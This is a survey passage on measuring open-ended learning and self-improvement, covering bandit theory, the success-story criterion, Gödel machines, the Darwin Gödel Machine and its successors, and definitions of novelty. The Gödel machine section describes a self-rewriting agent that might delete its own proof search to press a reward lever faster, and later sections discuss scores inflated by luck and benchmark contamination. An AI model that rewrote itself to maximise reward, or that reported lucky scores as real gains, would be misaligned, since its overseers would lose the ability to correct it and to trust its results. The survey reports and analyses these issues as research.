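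Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, showed that Thompson sampling can waste time when there are many actions. Suppose there are a huge number of arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some untried arm is almost certainly better than every arm tried so far, so Thompson sampling tries a new arm on nearly every pull and gets an average reward of about 0.5. A satisficing agent, to use Herbert Simon's term, settles for the first arm with a reward of at least 1 − ε, which it finds after about 1/ε pulls, however many arms there are. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted regret of Thompson sampling approaches 50 as the number of arms grows, while the satisficing agent's is at most 10 if ε is well chosen.

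The first good-enough arm is an example of a learning target, a limited body of information that guides decisions without identifying the whole environment. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) asked more generally which information an agent should seek and which it should keep. Russo and Van Roy answered part of this question with rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to calculate how far they can compress a message for a given loss of quality. For each shortfall D, they defined the least information needed to choose an action whose expected reward is within D of the best.

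Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, had the agent compute a new target at every step by minimising

information + β × expected squared shortfall from the best action.

If the designer sets β to zero, the agent aims to learn nothing. As β grows, its target approaches the best action, and the method turns into ordinary Thompson sampling.

Both versions measure the shortfall from a best action. If the best action earns v* on average, the least information needed for a shortfall of D is the bit-equivalent of v* − D. The bit-equivalent is therefore a small change to an older idea, but it matters for the row of switches, where rewards have no upper limit. A shortfall from the best is meaningless there, but we can still ask how much an agent has to know to earn 10.

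Ordinary Thompson sampling cannot choose an action on this machine, because any environment it draws contains infinitely many untested switches with positive values and the agent may turn on only finitely many. Restricting it to the first M switches lets it choose, but it then turns on about 16% of the untested ones. The values it drew for them are unrelated to their real values, so each loses 1 on average. With M = 1,000, the first pull loses about 159. A small fixed M avoids such losses, but M switches have only 2^M settings, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed M log 2, or 69 nats for 100 switches.

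Zhu and Van Roy let M grow. Their agent runs Thompson sampling in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on pulls, and the number of switches it uses in each block is proportional to the block's length. Suppose the number has just doubled from 50 to 100. If the agent has learned the first 50 well, they earn about 4.2 on the next pull, but the 50 new ones lose about 7.9, so the agent does worse than if it had left everything off. It then has the rest of the block to learn the new switches. Zhu and Van Roy prove that if the number of switches is a small enough fraction of the block's length, the reward lost while learning them is much smaller than the reward they later earn. The total reward over T pulls then grows in proportion to T². The average reward per pull and the average bit-equivalent, which is at least twice as large, both grow in proportion to T.

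No agent can beat this linear rate, because after t pulls the next pull's expected reward is at most t. But the constants in the proof are very conservative. They allow about one switch for every 18,000 pulls in a block, so around the millionth pull the agent uses fewer than 30 switches and earns less than 2.5 per pull. A practical agent could presumably add switches much faster.

Arumugam and colleagues had already proposed learning targets that change as the agent learns. Their faster method used such targets to learn π one digit at a time, while Zhu and Van Roy's agent always has another target to learn.

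### Endless learning with bounded reward

An environment can be open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. In the insatiable logistic bandit, the agent faces the same row of switches but only succeeds or fails. If the values of the switches that are on add up to x, the agent succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability is 0.5 when every switch is off and approaches 1 as x grows.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that

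B_ρ ≥ 2 log(1/(1 − ρ)) − 2 log 2.

A success rate of 90% therefore requires at least 3.2 nats, 99% requires at least 7.8, and 99.9% requires at least 12.4. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds 4.6 nats to this minimum.

They then describe an agent that tests one new switch on each pull and leaves on every switch it has found to be positive. After t pulls, its chance of failing on the next is at most about 4.5 × 0.943^t, a bound that falls tenfold about every 39 pulls. The minimum information needed for its success rate therefore rises by about 0.12 nats per pull forever. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the agent sees the exact probability of success after each pull. Zhu and Van Roy state that handling an agent that sees only successes and failures would add no technical difficulty. This is plausible, since such an agent could use every second pull to test a single switch.

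When rewards are bounded, an agent's bit-equivalent can keep rising at a steady rate even though its performance cannot, because raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% counts for about as much in bits as raising it from 90% to 99%. The practical value of later improvements depends on how often the agent acts. Raising the success rate from 99.999% to 99.9999% prevents nine failures a day if the agent acts a million times a day, but will almost certainly make no difference if it acts only a hundred times in all. An agent can therefore achieve open-ended learning even if its gains in reward soon become negligible.

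### Rare jackpots

The definition assigns a bit-equivalent of zero to every reward level in the digit game, in which naming the first k entries of a hidden sequence earns 2^k. This is strange because Arumugam and colleagues conjecture that, with these rewards and entries that average 4, the best player would keep exploring about half the time however long the game lasted.

In their example, each entry follows a geometric distribution with mean 4, so it carries about 2.25 nats. Naming ten entries earns 1,024 a day and requires 22.5 nats. An informant could instead reveal 40 entries about once in a billion days and nothing on the other days, when the player names no entries and earns 1. The player would still average 1,024 a day, because naming 40 entries earns about 1.1 trillion, but the hints would carry less than a ten-millionth of a nat per day on average. Longer sequences and rarer hints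 bring the information needed for that average as close to zero as we like. No agent can therefore raise its average bit-equivalent above zero, and the game is not open-ended.

Zhu and Van Roy stress that unbounded rewards and infinitely many actions do not make an environment open-ended, and the machine with known payments of 1 − 1/k shows why infinitely many actions are not enough. In the digit game, however, the player has to learn something new each time she raises the amount she can reliably earn. The trouble comes from averaging over rare jackpots, and it doesn't affect the insatiable bandits, because reward grows only in proportion to information in the linear bandit and cannot exceed 1 in the logistic one. A possible fix is to require the action to earn ρ with a probability of, say, at least 90%, instead of on average. The player would then need more information each time she doubled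 her reward.

### What the theorist has to supply

The bit-equivalent depends on the prior, the probabilities assigned to θ before the agent starts. Someone 90% sure which of two arms pays 0.6 needs 0.33 nats to earn 0.6, while someone with no idea needs 0.69. On the row of switches, the prior can determine whether the environment is open-ended. If the average value of a switch were 0.01 instead of −1, an agent could earn any amount by turning on enough unknown switches, and every bit-equivalent would be zero. With an average of −0.01, it would have to learn which switches to use, and the environment would be open-ended. Two designers with slightly different priors could therefore disagree about whether the same environment is open-ended.

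The expected rewards in the definition are also averages over all the machines that the prior allows, so one agent's record on one machine, however long, doesn't determine its average bit-equivalent. A theorist can calculate the average for a known algorithm and a known prior, but an owner who wants to know whether an agent has improved since last year needs another measure.

The definition replaces one optimum, the best reward, with another, the least information. The least information is a safer reference point because information cannot fall below zero and so always has a greatest lower bound, whereas rewards may have no upper bound. But it can be hard to calculate, and it assumes an ideal informant. On the row of switches, efficient hints reduce the information needed to earn ρ to 2ρ, but no agent could obtain those hints without first knowing the values.

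Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits and would need an extension for environments with changing situations. In a bandit, an agent can't ruin its prospects, build a useful tool or practise now to do better later. They also acknowledge that their agent needs a sequence of learning targets set in advance. Choosing that sequence is easy for the row of switches, where the untested switches are all alike and any order will do. In chemistry or chess, choosing what to learn next is a large part of the problem. The agent also has to remember ever more switches, which a bounded agent cannot do.

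*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes instead to measure progress by whether an agent develops a smaller and more reusable set of building blocks that it can combine in deeper and more varied ways. By this standard, the agent at the row of switches makes little progress, because learning one switch's value doesn't help it predict the next. A child who learns to multiply can use the method on numbers she has never seen, but the bit-equivalent does not distinguish such a method from a long list of facts if both require the same amount of information. The framework does not yet include a formula for its measure, and the paper calls for a mathematics of how agents select and combine their building blocks.

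## Judging an agent's changes against its own past

An owner who cannot calculate her agent's average bit-equivalent can still compare its performance before and after a change, and keep the change only if performance improves. This rule requires only a record of rewards or test scores, not knowledge of the best possible performance or a list of rival policies. Versions of the rule differ in the test used to judge whether a change has helped.

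### The success-story criterion

In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) applied the rule to an agent that has a single life and never restarts. Let R(t) be its total reward up to time t, and let t₁ < t₂ < ... < t_k be the times of the changes that still survive. The success-story criterion is

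R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < ... < (R(t) − R(t_k))/(t − t_k).

The reward per step since each surviving change must exceed the reward per step since every earlier surviving change and since the start of the agent's life. Time spent on learning and testing counts too, so a slow learning method must increase reward enough to make up for the time it takes.

Before each change, the agent stores the old settings. At a checkpoint, it compares the reward rate since the latest change with the rate since the surviving change before that, or since birth if there is none. If the first rate isn't higher, the agent restores the old settings and repeats the test on the next most recent change. It stops when a change passes or none is left.

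Suppose an agent makes changes A, B and C at steps 100, 200 and 300.

| Checkpoint | Total reward | Rate since birth | Since A | Since B | Since C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | | | | Make A |
| 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | | | Keep A, make B |
| 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | | Undo B, keep A, make C |
| 400 | 150 | 0.375 | 0.433 | | 0.60 | Keep A and C |

At step 300, the rate since B is below the rate since A, so the agent undoes B. It then tests A again, and A passes because 0.35 is above 0.30. At step 400, the remaining rates are 0.375, 0.433 and 0.60, which are in the required increasing order.

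The reward rate since a change exceeds the rate since the previous change exactly when it exceeds the rate between the two changes. The criterion therefore compares the average after each change with the average just before it, and credits the change with everything that happens later. The agent earned 0.40 per step between A and B but only 0.30 after B, so B fails the criterion.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on an agent that searched for programs to reach goals in a maze. The agent started with four goals and later had to reach up to seven. Each success made the instructions it had used more likely in future searches. The agent needed 1.82 million steps in total when it kept every change and 0.87 million when it undid those that failed the criterion, with the best learning rate for each method. It ended with 996 changes in the first case and 63 in the second.

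The largest gain came after the fifth goal. The agent had learned the shortest program for reaching it, but a slightly longer program would have been a better starting point for the sixth. When rewards stopped coming, the drop in the reward rate was enough to make the algorithm undo some of the changes, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner.

The criterion doesn't indicate how fast an agent will improve. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that reward will rise in every fixed interval or that the agent will find the best policy. An agent that never changes satisfies it trivially.

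### Proving that a rewrite will help

The success-story criterion judges a change after the agent has tried it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that must prove a change useful before making it. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known of the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine rewrites itself when it proves that

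utility of making this rewrite now > utility of carrying on without it.

Carrying on includes continuing the search, which may produce a better rewrite later. Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 1 a day. It considers a rewrite that would earn 3 a day, or 300 in total, but would prevent further search. If carrying on would lead to a rewrite worth 4 a day after 20 days, waiting is worth 20 + 80 × 4 = 340, so the machine should wait. If the better rewrite would take 60 days to find, waiting is worth 60 + 40 × 4 = 220, so the machine should switch now, provided it can prove this.

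Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal". He argues that the value of carrying on already takes account of every rewrite the search would find later, so a rewrite that beats carrying on also beats waiting for any of them. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and search procedure, and only if the axioms are consistent. A program the search would never find could be far better. The theorem compares two futures of the same machine, so it doesn't need a best possible agent or show that the machine has become one.

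The machine may also never find a proof. Some true statements about its own improvement may be unprovable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and with limited time it will miss many that it could prove. It also has to trust the program it turns into, which raises the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, humans cannot do much either. This reply underrates trial and error, since engineers often adopt changes because they worked in tests. The machine can use such evidence too, but only if its axioms already connect test results with future reward.

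A proven improvement can end the machine's ability to improve. If pressing a lever as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof search to save time. Schmidhuber accepts this consequence, and it is sensible if reward is all that matters.

*Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, uses a similar name for an idea that relies on an optimum. An agent's loss in an environment is the best available agent's score minus its own, and a Gödel agent has the smallest worst-case loss. If the best scores in two environments are 10 and 2, an agent that scores 8 and 0 has losses of 2 and 2, while one that scores 5 and 2 has losses of 5 and 0. The first agent is better by this definition because its worst-case loss is 2 rather than 5, although the second is optimal in one environment.

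### Replacing proof with tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proofs with coding tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to read, write and run code. The model stays fixed, but the agent can change its own tools, instructions and way of working. Since these changes are themselves coding tasks, the researchers assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself.

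In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive don't change.

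After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

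Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent wrote every change, scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which suggests the later agents had become better at writing changes as well as at solving tasks. When the system always modified its latest working version instead of choosing from the archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Both reduced versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

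The improvements also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the search, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was less consistent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. On a 200-task test, the second gain would be nine tasks, which could easily be chance.

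### Good agents with weaker descendants

An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wenyi Wang and colleagues identified this mismatch and designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address it. They judge an agent by its clade, the agents descended from it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls their measure clade-level metaproductivity.

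Suppose agent P scores 50% and its three children score 45%, 42% and 40%, while agent Q scores 40% and its children score 48%, 55% and 52%. P scores higher, but its children average 42% and Q's average 52%, so Q is the more promising parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling over the branches' success rates to choose which branch to extend, so one with few results still has a fair chance of being chosen.

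Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate the Gödel machine. This makes sense because both approaches value a change by what it leads to. But a real system can only estimate this value from the descendants an agent already has. A new agent has none, so its own score may be the best evidence available.

The same mismatch can arise when an agent improves at something other than coding. An agent doesn't learn to edit its own program by learning to write better poems. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that writes changes into one program that can edit both. They tested it on coding, reviewing research papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

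The system matched the gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and did better outside coding. Versions without self-improvement or without an archive made little or no progress. In another test, the researchers took agents that had improved at paper review and robotics and moved them to mathematical grading. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that writes changes, which had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. This is more direct evidence than a rising task score that the agents got better at improving, although Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that the improvement is unbounded or accelerating. In their main experiments, the tests, the underlying models and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed.

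### Falling prediction error

An agent can also measure its progress without a test set or an outside reward by comparing its own prediction errors at different times. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding such improvements in 1991. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used the idea in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). Their learning progress for an activity is

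earlier average error − recent average error.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching television static | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rolling a ball | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An agent that seeks large prediction errors would watch unpredictable static forever, while one that seeks small errors would keep watching a predictable clock. An agent that seeks progress would roll a ball until its predictions stopped improving, then try something else. Oudeyer and colleagues gave a robot dog this motivation and put it on a play mat with toys, where it tended to concentrate on one kind of activity for a while before moving on to another.

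The agent doesn't need to know the lowest prediction error it could reach on each activity, because that value cancels out of the difference between its earlier and later errors, just as the optimum cancels out when two regrets are compared.

In Schmidhuber's later version, compression progress, the agent tries to describe its whole experience in as few bits as possible. Let L(h; p) be the number of bits that method p needs to encode the history h. When the agent replaces an old method with a new one, its reward is

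L(h; p_old) − L(h; p_new).

If the old method needs 1,000 bits to encode a record and the new one needs 600, the reward is 400. Both methods encode the same record, so the agent can't gain by moving to a place that is easier to predict. Learning progress can reward such a move, because an agent that walks from a busy street into an empty room may make smaller errors without having learned anything.

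Neither reward can continue forever on a fixed record, because errors cannot fall below zero and descriptions cannot have negative length. Endless progress requires new experience that contains new patterns. An agent can also collect repeated rewards by forgetting and relearning the same thing, unless it is penalized when its errors increase. Even real progress may be useless for other purposes, since an agent could spend years learning to predict the cracks in one pavement.

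### Lucky scores

When a system tests many variants and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to choose one that was lucky. Suppose an owner tests 80 variants on 60 tasks, and every variant has an independent 20% chance of solving each task. The highest score will be about 33% on average, so reporting it would show a gain of 13 percentage points even though all the variants are equally good.

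The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% on SWE-bench is too high for luck of this kind to explain, and the researchers retested leading agents on up to 200 tasks. But the Polyglot results may show a smaller version of the effect. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, but the gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark.

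Requiring every accepted change to improve the score doesn't solve the problem. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) tested SkillOpt, a method that revises written instructions for a language model and accepts only changes that raise a validation score. They evaluated the chosen instructions on tasks not used in the optimization. In one of eight settings, the score fell from 59 correct answers out of 280 with the original instructions to 55 with the chosen ones. In a separate test where a weaker model wrote the changes, it fell from 937 to 921 out of 1,400. Drops this small may be due to chance, but neither result shows the improvement that the validation scores had suggested.

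Testing the old and new versions on fresh tasks removes this bias, but smaller gains take more tasks to detect. An owner needs about 5,000 independent tasks for each version to distinguish success rates of 50% and 52% with a margin of two standard errors, and 20,000 for a one-point difference. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces these numbers if the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same ones.

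This limits how long an owner can verify that an agent is still improving. If an agent's success rate at step t is 1 − 1/t, it rises by only about 0.0001 between steps 100 and 101. Detecting that rise would take about 8 million independent tests of each version. The agent would keep improving, but confirming each step would soon take more effort than the improvement was worth.

### Easier and harder environments

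A useless change to an agent can pass the success-story criterion because the environment improved. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 per step and makes a useless change at step 100. At step 150, the owner doubles all payments. By step 200, the agent has averaged 0.3 per step since the change, compared with 0.2 before it, so the change passes, and it will keep passing as long as payments stay high.

The agent can also make the opposite error and undo a good change. Suppose the change raises its reward from 0.2 to 0.3 per step, but payments halve at step 150. By step 300 the agent has averaged only 0.1875 per step since the change, which is less than it earned before, so it undoes the change and its reward falls from 0.15 per step to 0.1. Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that their method makes little sense in an environment where rewards keep falling whatever the agent does.

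An owner who can copy the agent avoids both errors by running the old and new versions under the same conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this when it tests its agents with the same model on the same tasks. Comparisons over time are harder to interpret if the model changes. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents share their experience when writing changes, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 71.0%. But the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 rounds and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last ten, so the new model may account for part of the rise.

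Weng and colleagues compared the methods more carefully. They gave a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine the same sequence of models and let it produce about the same number of agents, and it reached 56.7%. On Polyglot, their method scored 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine version scored 68.3%. These differences support the claim that sharing experience helps. The rise from 20.0% is weaker evidence of how much the agents improved themselves.

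### Changes that pay off later

A useful change may lower an agent's reward at first. Suppose a change lowers reward by 0.1 per step for 50 steps, then raises it to 0.1 per step above its original level. The agent recovers the lost reward only at step 100. If reward would otherwise have stayed constant, the success-story algorithm will undo the change at any checkpoint up to and including step 100, because it keeps a change only if the average reward per step since the change is strictly higher than before.

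The agent can learn to check less often. In one version of the algorithm, an instruction lets it postpone the next check until it has received a certain number of further rewards. This gives slow changes more time to show a benefit, but it also keeps bad ones in place for longer. No fixed delay suits every change, since some might need 1,000 steps before they help.

An archive offers another solution, because the system can develop a weaker agent without giving up a stronger one. On SWE-bench, two agents in the line leading to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but later descendants beat all their predecessors. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have cut off this line. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being selected, so the system can still explore any path, but a path that needs several steps that lower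 the score may take far too long. A single run already took about two weeks. An agent with a single life cannot use this method, because it has to live through every loss.

### When the test stays the same

A fixed test can be passed only once. On a test of 500 tasks, the best score can rise at most 500 times, and after that even a useful change leaves it the same. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, describe their system as open-ended, but they score each program on a minimisation problem by

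(starting value − value reached) / (starting value − best possible value).

If the starting value is 100 and the best possible value is 0, an agent that reaches 1 scores 0.99 and one that reaches 0.1 scores 0.999. The score cannot exceed 1, even if the agents can rewrite themselves in endless ways, and calculating it requires a known optimum for every problem.

A test can also stop measuring the intended skill before any agent gets the top score. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

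These faults don't invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. But they make it less clear what the agents gained, since a better way of working might help a model write new code or use solutions it had already seen. The transfer to Polyglot, which is less likely to have been part of the model's training, is some evidence that the improvement was more general.

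Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agents. This would remove the ceiling, but an agent that scores 60% on this year's tasks isn't necessarily better than one that scored 50% on last year's. An archive would let researchers rerun the old agent on the new tasks. That comparison could still favour the new agent if the system had chosen the tasks to suit it, so researchers should also run the new agent on the old tasks.

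## Novelty and learnability as tests of open-endedness

A fixed test has a top score, and scores from a changing test are hard to compare across years. Some researchers instead ask whether a system keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

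### Two conditions on an observer

Suppose a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or the successive policies of a learning agent. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict artifact T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is novel for this observer if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

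It is learnable if

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if and only if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that if the observer stops looking at time t, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always makes the later ones easier to predict.

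A fair die is a simple source of noise. If the observer uses the average of the first t rolls to predict a later roll, and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is 2.92 × (1 + 1/t), which is 3.21 after ten rolls and 2.95 after a hundred. The die is learnable because the observer's estimate of the average improves with more rolls, but it isn't novel because a roll in the distant future is no harder to predict than the next one.

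A clock that strikes from one to twelve and then starts again fails both the novelty and learnability conditions. Once the observer has recognised the pattern, its prediction loss is zero for every later hour, so the loss can't rise, as novelty requires, or fall, as learnability requires.

Suppose each aircraft design from a workshop keeps all the components of the previous design and adds one more. After seeing t designs, the observer knows only the components in them, so her loss on design T is the number of components she fails to predict, T − t. After ten designs, she would miss 40 components of design 50 and 90 of design 100, so the designs are novel. After 40 designs, she would miss only ten components of design 50, so they are also learnable.

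If the workshop built the same design twice in a row, it would fail the learnability test, because the observer would learn nothing from the second copy. Hughes and colleagues concede that learnability is strict and suggest allowing a small probability that the loss doesn't fall. That version still excludes a workshop that is certain to repeat a design.

### Systems that pass too easily

The definition also admits systems that hardly anyone would call open-ended. Suppose a lamp is either on or off and switches with probability 0.1 each minute. An observer who knows this can predict its state one minute ahead fairly well, but can do little better than guess its state an hour ahead. If the observer has watched the lamp up to minute t and predicts its state at minute T, the expected squared error is (1 − 0.64^(T−t))/4. This loss is 0.09 one minute ahead and 0.15 two minutes ahead, and it approaches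 0.25. It always rises with T and falls with t, so the lamp meets the conditions for both novelty and learnability, although it has only two states.

Requiring the loss to grow without bound would exclude the lamp, but not a drunkard who takes each step to the left or right at random. The best prediction of his position at time T is where the observer last saw him, at time t. The expected squared error is then T − t, the same as the loss for the aircraft workshop.

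*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler condition. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time t, it will eventually produce a token new to the observer. A token can be anything the process generates, such as a goal or a policy. The process must therefore produce infinitely many different tokens, which excludes the lamp. But the condition admits a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, even though its output is perfectly predictable.

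| System | Novel | Learnable | Always another new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | No | Yes | No |
| Clock | No | No | No |
| Aircraft workshop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drunkard's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counting | No | No | Yes |

Sigaud and colleagues apply their condition to agents that receive or choose goals. They call a learning problem open-ended if an open-ended process generates its goals. They acknowledge that counting to ever higher numbers and running at ever higher speeds that approach the agent's maximum both qualify. To exclude such cases, an observer could require "interestingly new" goals, or the process could generate new kinds of goals as well as new goals of each kind. They admit that the new kinds could be trivial too.

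Sigaud and colleagues' definition improves on Abel and colleagues' definition of continual learning, because a continual learner can switch among a few old policies forever. But Sigaud and colleagues go too far when they say that an agent with endlessly new goals obviously has to keep learning. Given enough memory, a program that has learned to add one can count to any new number without learning anything more.

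### Who is observing

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, an aerospace engineering student and a superintelligent alien looking at a series of aircraft designs. The mouse can't learn from the designs and the alien finds nothing new in them, so the series is open-ended only for the student.

Whether a series is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will find them novel and learnable until she starts to forget the earlier ones. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow. The series then stops being open-ended for her, even though the articles haven't changed.

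This dependence makes the definition a poor measure of improvement. Hughes and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. An average player can learn from its early versions, but eventually its style becomes too unusual to learn from. An oracle that knows the perfect strategy, and predicts only how often each version will beat that strategy, is never surprised, presumably because every version loses. Each version may beat the last, yet AlphaZero stops being open-ended for the player and was never open-ended for the oracle.

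An observer can test objectively by fixing the loss in advance and recording her predictions, but no finite record can show that novelty will continue. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. For AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, they give a horizon of about a month because its novelty began to level off after that much training.

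Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting an agent's new goals and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total grows like a logarithm, but not if it approaches a constant. These curves can be hard to tell apart. An agent that has mastered 10 log t goals after t hours has 69 after 1,000 hours and only 76 after 2,000, so it may look as if it is about to stop mastering new goals.

### Lessons from artificial life

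Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in software and other artificial systems, faced these problems earlier. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) names continuing adaptive novelty and continuing growth of complexity as two widely accepted signs of open-ended evolution. "Adaptive" is meant to exclude changes that make no difference to survival.

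Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure adaptive novelty in 1998. Each component of a population, such as a gene, has a counter that rises for as long as the component persists. They also run a "shadow" version of the model, in which selection is random, to see how long components persist by luck. Roughly speaking, evolution is unbounded if new components keep outlasting this baseline and total activity keeps growing. The fossil record met this criterion, but Echo, John Holland's computer model of evolution, did not. Channon and colleagues report that Packard and John McCaskill have since found a continuing supply of new activity in several versions of Genelife, in which each live cell of the Game of Life carries its own genome.

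These statistics use a baseline instead of an optimum, but they measure persistence, and a parasite can persist by making its hosts worse off. They can show that selection is occurring without showing that anything has improved on a fixed scale.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used novelty differently, as a way to search. In experiments published in 2011, they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. One method favoured robots that finished close to the exit. The other, novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where other robots had finished. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for the first method. The first method gave high scores to robots that got stuck close to the exit, even though they were no nearer to finding the way out.

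The result shows that ignoring a goal can help to reach it, but not that novelty is progress, because Lehman and Stanley still counted a run as successful only if a robot reached the exit. When they removed the outer wall, robots could count as novel simply by wandering off in another direction, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

### Can a fixed detector work?

An observer needs a description of what came before in order to call something new. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) distinguish variation, innovation and emergence. As *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains, variation fits the current model of the system, innovation requires changing the model, and emergence requires changing the concepts used to build it. If the model describes aircraft with propellers, a longer wing is a variation and a jet engine is an innovation. Fleets that act as single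 units might count as emergence if the concepts covered only individual aircraft. On this definition, a system that produces only variations, however many, is not open-ended.

Stepney and Hickinbotham conclude in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) that an open-ended system will eventually change in ways that the model describing it doesn't cover, and that any measure based on that model will miss. They applied several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which programs copy one another and parasites can evolve. According to Channon and colleagues, Stepney and Hickinbotham used general measures first and then designed others for particular innovations in these runs.

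Hughes and colleagues disagree with the sceptical argument that measurement misses the point, and their observer does update her model as she sees more artifacts. But the argument still applies to her because she has to fix the loss beforehand. If the loss compares only the shapes of wings, she will miss the invention of the jet engine.

The argument is weaker against measures of performance. Comparing how far a jet and a propeller plane can fly without refuelling is as easy as comparing two jets, because measuring distance doesn't require a list of their parts. There may be no fixed description that captures every kind of novelty, but a fixed measure can still compare machines that its inventor never imagined.

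### New and learnable, but no better

Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent can keep producing new and learnable policies without acquiring information that improves its performance. In the aircraft workshop example, the loss T − t is the same whether each new component makes the aircraft fly further or only decorates its tail. Their own definition, which uses the bit-equivalent, excludes the decorations because it counts only information needed for a higher reward.

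An agent can also improve without producing anything novel. If arm k of a slot machine pays 1 − 1/k, an agent that pulls the arms in order earns more each time, but an observer who has worked out the rule can predict every pull. Novelty and learnability together are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement.

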